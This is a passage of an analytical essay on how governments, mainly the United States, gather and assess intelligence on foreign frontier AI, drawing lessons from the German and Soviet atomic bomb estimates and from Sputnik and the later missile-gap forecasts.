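# How Governments Gather and Assess Intelligence on Foreign Frontier AI

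## What intelligence on foreign AI is and why surprise happens

Intelligence, as governments use the word, is information that officials gather and interpret so that leaders can act on threats and opportunities. Intelligence on foreign frontier AI covers other countries' most capable general-purpose AI models and the chips, money and people behind them. Most public evidence about this work concerns the United States watching China.

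The American system is also the easiest to describe, because the US government publishes many of its rules. Eighteen agencies and offices do the intelligence work. Some are large, such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Others are small offices inside the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury. A Director of National Intelligence coordinates them through an office known as ODNI. According to ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, their customers under the law are the president, the National Security Council, heads of departments, senior military commanders and Congress.

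### From a question to an estimate

Suppose an official on the National Security Council asks when a Chinese laboratory will have a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes six steps for answering such a question: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

American intelligence agencies cannot watch everything, so a formal ranking tells them which subjects get collectors and analysts first. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* (2021) called this ranking perhaps the most important administrative tool in American intelligence. ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a directive of January 2021, sets the rules for it. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier. Cabinet secretaries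 and agency heads submit requests, and a senior expert on each topic sorts out the competing claims. Only the Director of National Intelligence may change a priority, whether after a routine review, on the president's orders or when something new comes up. The directive also provides for lowering a subject's priority.

Agencies then tag their collection requests and research programmes with a common set of codes, which lets ODNI check how much work went into each priority. The rankings also feed into budgets. If Chinese cyber models already rank high, collectors will probably be working on the subject when the official asks about it, but if they rank low, analysts may have to answer from whatever is already in the files.

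The agencies recognise six kinds of collection. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

| Kind of collection | What it covers | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence | Public or commercially available material | A technical paper that gives the number of chips behind a model |
| Human intelligence | Information from people | An engineer's account of a laboratory's plans |
| Signals intelligence | Intercepted communications and other signals | Messages between a chip broker and a data-centre operator |
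| Imagery intelligence | Pictures from cameras, radar and similar sensors | A satellite picture of a half-built data centre |
| Geospatial intelligence | Imagery combined with maps and other data about places | A map matching data centres to substations and power lines |
| Measurement and signature intelligence | Physical traces that identify or characterise a target | Heat from cooling equipment, as a clue to how hard a site is working |

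The boundaries between the categories are looser than they appear in the table. A satellite picture that a company sells to anyone who pays is both imagery and open-source material. According to ODNI, military attachés and debriefers who operate openly collect most human intelligence, though most people equate it with spying.

Processing makes the collected material usable for analysts by translating, decoding or organizing it. All-source analysts then combine the secret and public material. When nobody on their side directly knows the answer, as with the Chinese cyber model, they write an estimate.

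Vague wording in estimates has caused misunderstandings, even among the people who approved it. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled an American estimate of March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a senior State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant, Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, having assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

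ODNI's current *Analytic Standards* (2015) define "unlikely" as a probability of 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" as 55 to 80 and "very likely" as 80 to 95. Analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and may not state both in the same sentence. An analyst could write that a Chinese laboratory will likely have the cyber model within a year, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the evidence comes from two job advertisements and a rumour. The standards also require analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and consider other explanations.

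The finished estimate goes to the official who asked. Further questions from that official start the process again.

### Three questions that sound like one

An official who asks "How good is their AI?" may want to know what a rival's systems can do now, what they will be able to do by a certain date, or what the rival intends to do with them. Each question requires different evidence, and a good answer to one may be little help in answering another.

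One of Kent's examples applies well to foreign AI. A briefing officer reports from aerial photographs that a foreign country has a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. The officer adds that the airfield is almost certainly military. This is knowable, but the photographs make it only about 90 per cent certain. Finally, the officer suggests that the owners will probably lengthen the runway. There may be no one who knows whether they will, because the owners may not have decided.

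Present capability falls under Kent's first heading if anyone can use the model, because analysts can test it. If the model is kept inside a laboratory, its capability falls under the second heading, and analysts have to infer it from circumstantial evidence, as with the military airfield. Intention falls under the third heading. Unlike in Kent's airfield example, a company's plans and its government's plans may differ, so an analyst has to know whose intention the question is about.

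Forecasts of what a foreign laboratory will achieve by a given date are only partly knowable. Analysts may be able to learn that the laboratory has already ordered the chips and broken ground on the building. But a training run can turn out worse or better than its designers expected, so even stealing their plans would not settle the forecast. This uncertainty differs from Kent's unknowables, which came from choices the other side had yet to make, because it can remain after the laboratory has made its choices.

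### What makes frontier AI an unusual target

Private companies build most frontier AI. They deal with investors, customers and job applicants, so they leave public traces that a weapons ministry would not. But a ministry may know little about what its country's laboratories have achieved, in which case spying on it will not help much. The people best placed to judge a foreign model also tend to work in industry and universities rather than in the government gathering the intelligence.

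Laboratories also publish a lot. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue that academic papers, patents and international commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies. They say the hard part is working out which developments will matter, which takes technical skill. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, had already urged the intelligence agencies to put more weight on scientific and technical intelligence and to improve their analysts' technical skills in *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* (2021).

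"Ample" may be too generous for frontier AI, though, because publication is voluntary. When a laboratory keeps its best model for internal use or delays its release, the public record lags the state of the art by an unknown amount. The gap is likely to be widest for the systems a government most wants to know about.

The speed of AI development makes these problems worse. In Kent's day, a draft estimate went through about twenty experts and a board before reaching a committee of agency chiefs. A few weeks' delay does limited harm when the subject is a missile that takes years to design and deploy. But a leading AI model may keep its position for only a few months, so a careful estimate can be accurate yet describe a model that its makers have already replaced. ODNI requires analysis to reach readers in time for them to act on it, which may be its hardest standard to meet in this field.

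### What counts as a technological surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a technology-related development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The development must surprise the decision makers responsible for the relevant policy, though specialists may have expected it for years. Their main example of this is DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose model startled Washington in January 2025.

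A weakness of this definition is that it requires a major response, so officials' reaction helps determine whether an event was strategic. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that this makes the label somewhat discretionary. Taken literally, the definition would exclude a real shift in power that a government ignored and could include a minor event that caused panic. It seems safer to ask first whether the planning assumptions were wrong, and to treat the size of the response as a sign of how firmly officials had held those assumptions.

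Langan Riekhof and Lin sort surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which they strike:

- **Emergence:** a discovery overturns accepted science. Cold fusion would have done so had it worked. Its failure is a reminder that early reports of a breakthrough can be hard to tell from error or hype.
- **Timing:** officials expect the technology, but later. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, is the standard case.
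- **Application:** people find an unforeseen use for something that already exists, as when soldiers in Ukraine turned hobby camera drones into artillery spotters and grenade carriers.
- **Diffusion:** a technology spreads faster or further than anyone planned for. Electric light took almost 70 years from Edison's bulb to reach most American households, and smartphones and language models have moved far more quickly.
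- **Later effects:** consequences appear long afterwards or in another field, sometimes in combination with other technologies. Asbestos had many industrial uses before researchers linked it to cancer.

Langan Riekhof and Lin expect the greatest future risks to come from unplanned applications and long-run disruption. They may well be right about society as a whole, but for an agency watching foreign AI, timing looks like the more pressing category. People in the field already know roughly what the leading laboratories are trying to build, and an official who must decide on export controls this year needs to know when they are likely to succeed.

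### Four causes of surprise

Much of what scholars know about surprise comes from the study of military attacks. Langan Riekhof and Lin draw from that literature four conditions that help to produce surprise. The first is deception, as when Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises. The second is false assumptions. In 1968, American analysts in Vietnam detected a Communist build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. The third is inattention, such as before COVID-19, when decision makers busy with current events set aside numerous warnings of a pandemic. The fourth is the failure of information to reach the right person. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers slowed the sharing of intelligence between foreign-focused agencies and domestic law enforcement.

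Real cases tend to combine these. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 involved all four, and enough is public about who held which warning to examine the case in some detail.

Israel's military intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan in April 2022, about 18 months before the attack, according to *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024). The plan, which the Israelis named "Jericho Walls", described a rocket barrage, drone strikes on border cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing on paragliders and motorcycles. Senior intelligence officers judged it beyond Hamas's ability and believed Hamas did not want another war. No report of the plan reached the top military leadership, the defence minister or the prime minister. Shortly before the attack, a soldier posted on the border wrote to a superior that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. Senior intelligence officers dismissed this and similar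 reports.

Hamas's October 7 raid surprised Israel partly because Israeli officials were focused on other threats. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses found that senior officials had ranked Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank above Hamas. Military and intelligence officials then moved resources away from Gaza, which limited collection on Hamas. Hamas encouraged this inattention. Its members discussed the raid only through couriers and secure landlines, and they spoke openly of a decision to avoid new hostilities on lines they knew the Israelis had compromised (Wirtz 2024, *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*).

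Wirtz explains the Israeli disbelief with an idea from the strategy scholar Michael Handel, who observed that the riskier an operation is, the less likely it seems to its victim, which in turn makes it less risky. A weak attacker plans to strike an opponent who isn't ready, but the strong defender finds the plan absurd because it assumes its own forces will be alert. The Israelis mostly accepted that the reports of planning and training were accurate, and they judged the military balance correctly, but they wrongly assumed that Hamas would have to fight its way through a prepared army.

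Some of this applies to AI. An analyst who has counted a rival's chips correctly may still dismiss what the rival is attempting by assuming it must use chips the way American laboratories do. A laboratory might also deceive, either by hiding how it obtained its hardware or by exaggerating a result to impress investors. Unlike Hamas, though, an AI laboratory usually doesn't need surprise for its plan to work. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that a technology can upset a government's plans without anyone intending it to.

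### Collection, analysis, warning and response

Whatever the causes of a surprise, the system can break down at any of four stages. Collection fails when nobody gathers the necessary information. Analysis fails when the agencies have the information but misread it. Warning fails when someone reaches the right judgement but delivers it too late, too vaguely or to the wrong person. Response fails when the decision maker gets a clear warning but does too little.

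The distinction matters because the remedies have almost nothing in common. An agency that misreads its satellite images needs better analysts, not more satellites, and neither will help if ministers do not want to hear from it. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts studied cases including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He concluded that surprise attacks succeed mainly because political leaders disbelieve warnings, and only secondarily because intelligence services fail to give any.

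The Israeli case partly supports Betts. In the summer of 2023, the leaders of two intelligence agencies warned that Israel's enemies saw its domestic turmoil as weakness and might go to war. *Bringing Politics Back In* argues that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discounted the warning because it conflicted with the government's political priorities. That was a failure of response. But the same agencies had also failed in analysis, by misjudging Hamas's abilities, and in warning, by keeping the attack plan from senior leaders. Collection had produced the plan, even though resources had been moved elsewhere.

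These verdicts affect who gets blamed. An account that stresses leaders' disbelief is convenient for intelligence agencies, but Langan Riekhof and Lin worry that an emphasis on failed warnings lets policymakers avoid answering for their own inaction. They want reviews to examine why officials drew up no contingency plans.

Hindsight can also make warnings look better than they were. Wirtz's *Theory of Surprise* observes that after almost any surprise, investigators can find accurate evidence, or even a prophetic analysis, somewhere in the intelligence pipeline. A critique in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, objects that many studies of surprise attack treat such finds as proof that the warning was good enough, without comparing them with the indicators present when no attack followed. A paper that correctly predicted a Chinese breakthrough is much weaker evidence of good warning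 if twenty others that year predicted breakthroughs that never came. The critique also distinguishes failing to foresee an attack from failing to prepare for an unforeseen one, and a government can be at fault for the second even when the first was excusable.

Warnings can partly succeed, and Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges the habit of scoring them as either successes or failures. An agency may foresee a development but get the date wrong, or convince one department and not another. Working out where a warning failed therefore requires dated evidence of what the agencies held, what they concluded, who read the conclusion and what that reader did. For secret programmes, such evidence often stays classified for decades, which is one reason the best-documented cases of technological surprise are old.

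## The German and Soviet atomic bombs, 1942 to 1949

The atomic bomb is among the best documented of these historical cases, because the US government has declassified many of its estimates. American officials overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb and underestimated the Soviet Union's. During the Second World War they feared a German bomb that was far from complete. Later they expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

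Intelligence services had little practice at this work. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes scientific intelligence as an entirely new field in these years, when a country's scientists, laboratories and scientific education first became key to assessing that country.

### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German physicists had begun uranium research two years before the Americans, as HistoryNet recounts, and Germany had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied raids damaged it. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and according to an article in The New York Review of Books, nobody could think of a use for it except to cause a chain reaction in uranium.

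In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own and might have started earlier. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

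That same month Hitler decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. German officials also underestimated the Americans, who were overestimating the Germans, and thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

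British intelligence had largely worked this out by the end of 1943. It had an informant in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. It could also follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but that the evidence was indirect and negative, and that someone still had to explain the reports that Germany had enough raw material. His caution was reasonable, because a hidden programme and a non-existent one can look the same from outside, but only an army occupying Germany could have obtained the proof he wanted.

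### What Alsos found

By then Groves had created a unit to follow the Allied armies and find out how close Germany was to a bomb. Its code name was Alsos, Greek for "grove", which infuriated him when he learned of it. The first team assembled in Algiers on 14 December 1943 to go into Italy, according to the Nevington War Museum's *ALSOS Missions*. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash commanded the mission, and the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit became its scientific head. Its teams looked for scientists, laboratories, documents and uranium ore, and tested river water for radioactivity from a possible German reactor. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) credits them with capturing most of the key German scientists and thousands of research documents.

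The most important find came at Strasbourg in November 1944. Clues from France and the Netherlands had pointed to the university there, where the Nazis had installed several leading scientists. According to Big Think, Pash caught some of the physicists disguised as medics, but they would not talk. Goudsmit read their papers and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time.

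Goudsmit's main conclusion about the German programme was right, but he misjudged its scientists. He persuaded himself that Heisenberg and his colleagues had never understood how a bomb would work, misled partly by some of the documents and partly by his own prejudices. This error did not undermine his main conclusion because, whatever Heisenberg understood, Germany had never built the industrial plant needed for a bomb.

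The finding did not slow the American programme, which continued with Japan as the target. Groves still saw some possibility of a German bomb until the Allies had captured the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June, well before Strasbourg, he was describing the race in the past tense. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that there was no race with Germany.

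### How wrong the Soviet estimate was

After the war, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for predicting the first Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces how ORE's predictions changed, and was written by Steury, who worked on the CIA's history staff.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
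| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The 1948 entry comes from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman from the agency's director, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter. Hillenkoetter gave mid-1950 as "the earliest date by which it is remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have completed a bomb, "but the most probable date is believed to be mid-1953". He also estimated that the Soviet Union would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if it completed the first in 1953, and at most 50 if it completed the first in 1950.

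The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date in the memorandum and three years and ten months before the most probable one. Langan Riekhof and Lin, whose Hoover paper uses the test as an example of surprise in timing, write that it came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. They cite this same memorandum, but it does not support that figure. Five years is the interval between the memorandum and its most probable date, which may be where the number came from. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, gives the error as one to four years, which fits the documents.

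Officials at the time also disagreed about how wrong they had been. In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the error was only a few months and that he did not think the CIA had been taken by surprise. The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, then read out that year's estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A Republican senator called it a very bad mis-estimate. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified record of the hearing, calls Hillenkoetter defensive. The wording of the memorandum also weakens his defense, because he was measuring the error from a date that he had described to the president as only remotely possible, and the Soviets had the bomb even before then.

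### Why the estimate failed

Many of ORE's analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers who had come from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, with some help from secret sources, but the Soviet interior ministry ran the programme under very tight security. By March 1948, CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. In his memorandum, Hillenkoetter admitted that it was impossible to determine the project's exact status or its schedule.

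So the analysts estimated what they thought they could measure, chiefly uranium, and used the history of the American project to work out when the Soviets would have a bomb. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often had 1 or 2 per cent. The Americans and British had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. Analysts concluded that scarcity would hold the Soviets back, whatever help they had from spies or captured German scientists. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reasoned similarly and forecast a bomb by January 1951, which was also too late, though by much less.

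The uranium figures were based on prewar geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals for which Western analysts had only indirect evidence, from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. According to Steury, so much calcium of that purity had no non-nuclear use.

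The calcium implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But ORE estimated that they had only 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground and 514 tons of oxide already available. At 60 tons a month, the reserves would have lasted about three years. In a report of 1 June 1947, ORE took this mismatch as a reason to doubt the scale of the programme rather than the ore estimate. It accepted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but said the known ore could not support them and that the Soviets probably had metal for no more than a very small pilot reactor.

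More confirmation came in July 1947, when a source at Bitterfeld produced shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German specialists was making uranium metal. CIA tests later that year showed that the calcium was suitable for this. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant also supported the source's production figures.

The June 1947 report did include a better forecast as its worst case. The Americans had run their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, two years and seven months later. If the Soviets had a comparable reactor in June 1947 and kept the American pace, they would have a bomb in January 1950. ORE called this date the absolute lower limit, but the first Soviet test came about four months before it. The American timetable was therefore a reasonable guide. Most of the error came from the belief that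 a shortage of uranium would keep the Soviets from matching it.

By July 1949, eight weeks before the test, the evidence looked stronger. A State Department cover note to that month's estimate said that reliable intelligence was at last backing up earlier educated guesses. There was definite proof of a large heavy-water programme, and signs that the Soviets had completed a plant for extracting plutonium. But analysts thought that more than 80 per cent of Soviet uranium came from outside the country, mostly from mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia, and they expected the Saxon mines to run out in about a year. They had not heard even low-grade rumours of the pure graphite needed for the other main type of reactor. If the Soviets were using only heavy water, they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. The note conceded that a graphite reactor could not be ruled out, but the most probable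 date for a first Soviet bomb did not change.

Espionage explains part of the error. ORE did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project, and it still held this view in July 1950, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for them at Los Alamos. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years before the CIA's most probable date. The Soviets also had the American government's published account of the project, and they knew that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known when they began.

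Steury, a CIA historian, adds that captured German expertise should have worried the analysts more because Heisenberg had been "on the verge of building a bomb" in 1945. Alsos, however, had found that he was not close. The better reason to worry was that the Germans in Soviet hands were producing uranium metal, which the CIA knew from a physicist who had been to Elektrostal for a job interview.

Several agencies shared responsibility for intelligence on the Soviet bomb. A small nuclear group inside the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was supposed to combine what other agencies supplied, but ORE's leaders were preoccupied with Soviet intentions, the Berlin blockade and the Italian election. None of the about 80 estimates ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The CIA's clandestine officers had collected the Bitterfeld material, but ORE discounted it in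 its estimates. The Air Force was responsible for detecting tests. By 1949 a joint committee of six departments and agencies was writing the regular forecasts, and a review that year criticised ORE for a lack of coordination in scientific intelligence.

The separation between these offices continued after the test. Savage's *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff* records that George Kennan told his planning staff at the State Department on the afternoon of 19 September 1949 that the government had learned of an atomic explosion in Russia. The next day ORE issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

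Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter that month of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant estimates of uranium supply based on old geology. Steury reads this as a criticism of analysis rather than collection, and the Bitterfeld case supports his reading. Collectors had missed the Urals mines, but they had supplied good reason to suspect that the mines existed.

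### How aircraft detected the test

The United States knew about the explosion only because it had prepared to look for one. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, told the air force to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. An atmospheric explosion throws radioactive debris high into the air, and winds carry debris from the Soviet Union east across the Pacific. Weather aircraft could catch it on filter papers mounted outside the fuselage. The air force tried this during American bomb tests in 1948 and was flying routine patrols by the spring of 1949.

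On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska at 18,000 feet. According to Northrup and Rock's 1966 account in the CIA's internal journal, a filter paper exposed for three hours on the flight gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alarm threshold of 50. The Air Force had lowered the threshold from 100 a month earlier, but a second paper from the same flight read 153, which exceeded the old threshold too. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural causes such as earthquakes had produced the first 111.

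Hillenkoetter was cautious in his report to Truman on 9 September. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among four possible causes. The others were a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant. A volcano north of Japan had been active on 2 September.

To settle the matter, the Air Force flew 92 special missions between Guam, the North Pole and the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Britain sent up its own aircraft when the cloud approached Scotland. Chemists at Los Alamos and at a contractor, Tracerlab, measured the products of nuclear fission in the debris. These decay at different known rates, so the chemists could use the ratios between them to calculate when the fission had happened. They also found that the bomb had used plutonium surrounded by uranium.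 Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and found that the debris had come from Asia in the last days of August. Later, analysts found faint signals in old acoustic records, which they used to locate the explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and to estimate its force at about 20 kilotons.

The programme had been short of money throughout. A Pentagon research board that controlled the budget doubted that the programme was worth the cost and approved only part of the Air Force's plans. The programme's initial requirement of $30 million shrank to $12 million and then to $6 million. On 16 September, when Soviet debris was already in the laboratories, the board ordered further spending to stop. The Air Force had to persuade the chairman to reverse the order.

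Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, a little earlier than some of his advisers wanted, because a rumour was about to reach the press. The Soviet leaders had kept the test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect it. Air sampling could not give advance warning of the test, but without it ORE might have gone on forecasting that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953 for months or years after the Soviets had one.

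### Did wrong estimates drive the race?

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe the bomb had been developed incautiously, largely because of inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Her example is the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, which the project carried out despite a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. She argues that a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks might take similar risks if the government wrongly believed it was in a close race.

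The record on Germany in 1942 supports much of this. Scientists such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein pressed for an American bomb mainly because they feared a German one, and that fear was mistaken. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, the only source that Hastings-Woodhouse cites for the claim, says that the scientists were "surely right" to sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. It argues that better intelligence might have made the sprint unnecessary. A government can overestimate a rival and still act sensibly on the evidence it has, especially when the danger is a Nazi atomic bomb.

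The claim is weaker for the later years of the war. Fear of a German bomb had started the project and set its pace, but by the end of 1944 the people running it had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, and they carried on at full speed. The Trinity test took place in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered, so a false belief about German progress cannot explain why anyone accepted the risk that month. Better intelligence would probably have mattered most before the Americans committed themselves in 1942.

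American analysts made the opposite error about the Soviet Union. Before August 1949, they thought the Soviets were further from a bomb than they were, which gave Washington a reason to relax. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not contradict this. Its example of overestimating the Soviets concerns missiles in the late 1950s, and it says the Soviet Union had no serious nuclear programme during the war.

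Hastings-Woodhouse's advice is sounder than her history. She wants the people who track a rival's AI to be separate from those building their own country's systems, who might exaggerate the rival's progress to justify going faster. Compton's 1942 warning shows the problem, since he was arguing for his own laboratory's work. Groves ran both the bomb project and the mission to find out whether it had a competitor. This arrangement could favour the more alarming view even if both men were sincere.

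Underestimating a rival can also intensify an arms race once the truth comes out. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the Soviet test helped push the United States towards the hydrogen bomb. It also helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for a huge increase in military spending. Some of the new estimates overstated Soviet capability. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951.

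## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. A country that can put a satellite into orbit has most of the technology it needs to send a nuclear warhead to another continent. The American government had expected the satellite, but many Americans concluded that it had again failed to foresee a Soviet advance, as with the atomic test of 1949. The government's serious mistake came afterwards, when its agencies forecast hundreds of intercontinental missiles that the Soviets did not build.

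### The warnings before Sputnik

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The Soviets soon announced the same intention, so American officials knew of the plan and needed intelligence on the launch date.

In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's own journal, Ryan and Keeley (2017) trace the agency's attempts to estimate when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, advised the deputy director that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally able to launch one. A national estimate of December 1955 gave 1958 as the date by which the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite. A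 month later the CIA's scientific office told the Pentagon that the Soviets could do it in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no expense.

By March 1957 the intelligence agencies had identified the correct year for the first Soviet satellite. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957) said that the Soviet Union was capable of orbiting one that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. Copies went to the White House, the National Security Council and the departments of State and Defense, among others. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, also briefed the council and the president in person.

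The agencies never determined which month the Soviets would launch the satellite. In April 1957 analysts saw signs that the Soviets were preparing a launch, but could not tell whether it would be a satellite or a missile test. In July the CIA reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite would go up in September or October. That same month Dulles wrote to the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin to put a probability on the timing. On 30 September the CIA circulated a report from a conference in Washington, where another Soviet scientist had said that the satellite was still undergoing tests. The Soviets launched it on the last day of the conference.

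Eloise Page, who worked in a CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, later recalled a much better warning. She said the unit knew by May 1957 that the launch would come between 20 September and 4 October. She said she urged the colonel who ran the CIA's missile division to circulate this, but he refused because the information came from the Soviets and he believed nothing they said. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July of a September or October launch, so Page may have misremembered the month. If the rest of her account is right, a good tactical warning reached the CIA's own analysts but went no further.

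A 1958 CIA review noted that the agency had said the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, then admitted, "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." This seems a little hard on the March estimate. Its analysts expected the Soviets to make a major effort to be first and thought they could succeed that year, which is close to a prediction.

### Who was surprised

Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October 1957 that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", and his staff secretary later confirmed that the president had been expecting a Soviet satellite for years. In 1955 his administration had chosen a Navy rocket called Vanguard, still under development, over an Army proposal that used an existing missile and could have been ready a year earlier. Eisenhower wanted to keep the satellite from slowing the military missile programme or exposing its technology.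 He also wanted to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries, which would later help American reconnaissance satellites.

CIA officers had warned since 1954 that the first country into orbit would gain great prestige, and a policy paper that Eisenhower approved in May 1955 made the same point. Eisenhower gave that point little weight, and although his administration foresaw the launch, it misjudged how people would react.

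Neither the public nor most of Congress had seen any of the estimates. Representative William Minshall accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the agency had kept senior members fully informed. The CIA's records only partly support Russell. They show eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two committees in 1956 and 1957, but no mention of the satellite estimate.

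Langan Riekhof and Lin count Sputnik as a strategic surprise because a country that Americans thought backward launched the first satellite. The launch does not fit their definition well, because the CIA had repeatedly warned the decision makers responsible for satellite policy. It fits better if Congress counts as a decision maker, which is reasonable because Congress controlled the money for the response.

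Ryan and Keeley call the episode a success for American intelligence. Where they published may have influenced that judgment, though they also quote evidence against it. Herbert Scoville, who had run the CIA's scientific intelligence, told trainees in 1961 that the agency had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", because it had too few hard facts to persuade anyone to act. The agency also knew much less about the rocket than about the satellite. In the March 1957 estimate, analysts wrote that they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were developing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), but the Soviets tested one five months later.

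### The forecast of 500 missiles

In March 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. In December, after the missile test and two Sputniks, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate, put the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It said the Soviets might be running a "crash" programme and could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years. The evidence from the test range was four launches, two of which had carried satellites. The March forecast was closer, since the Soviets had only four operational launchers in mid-1960.

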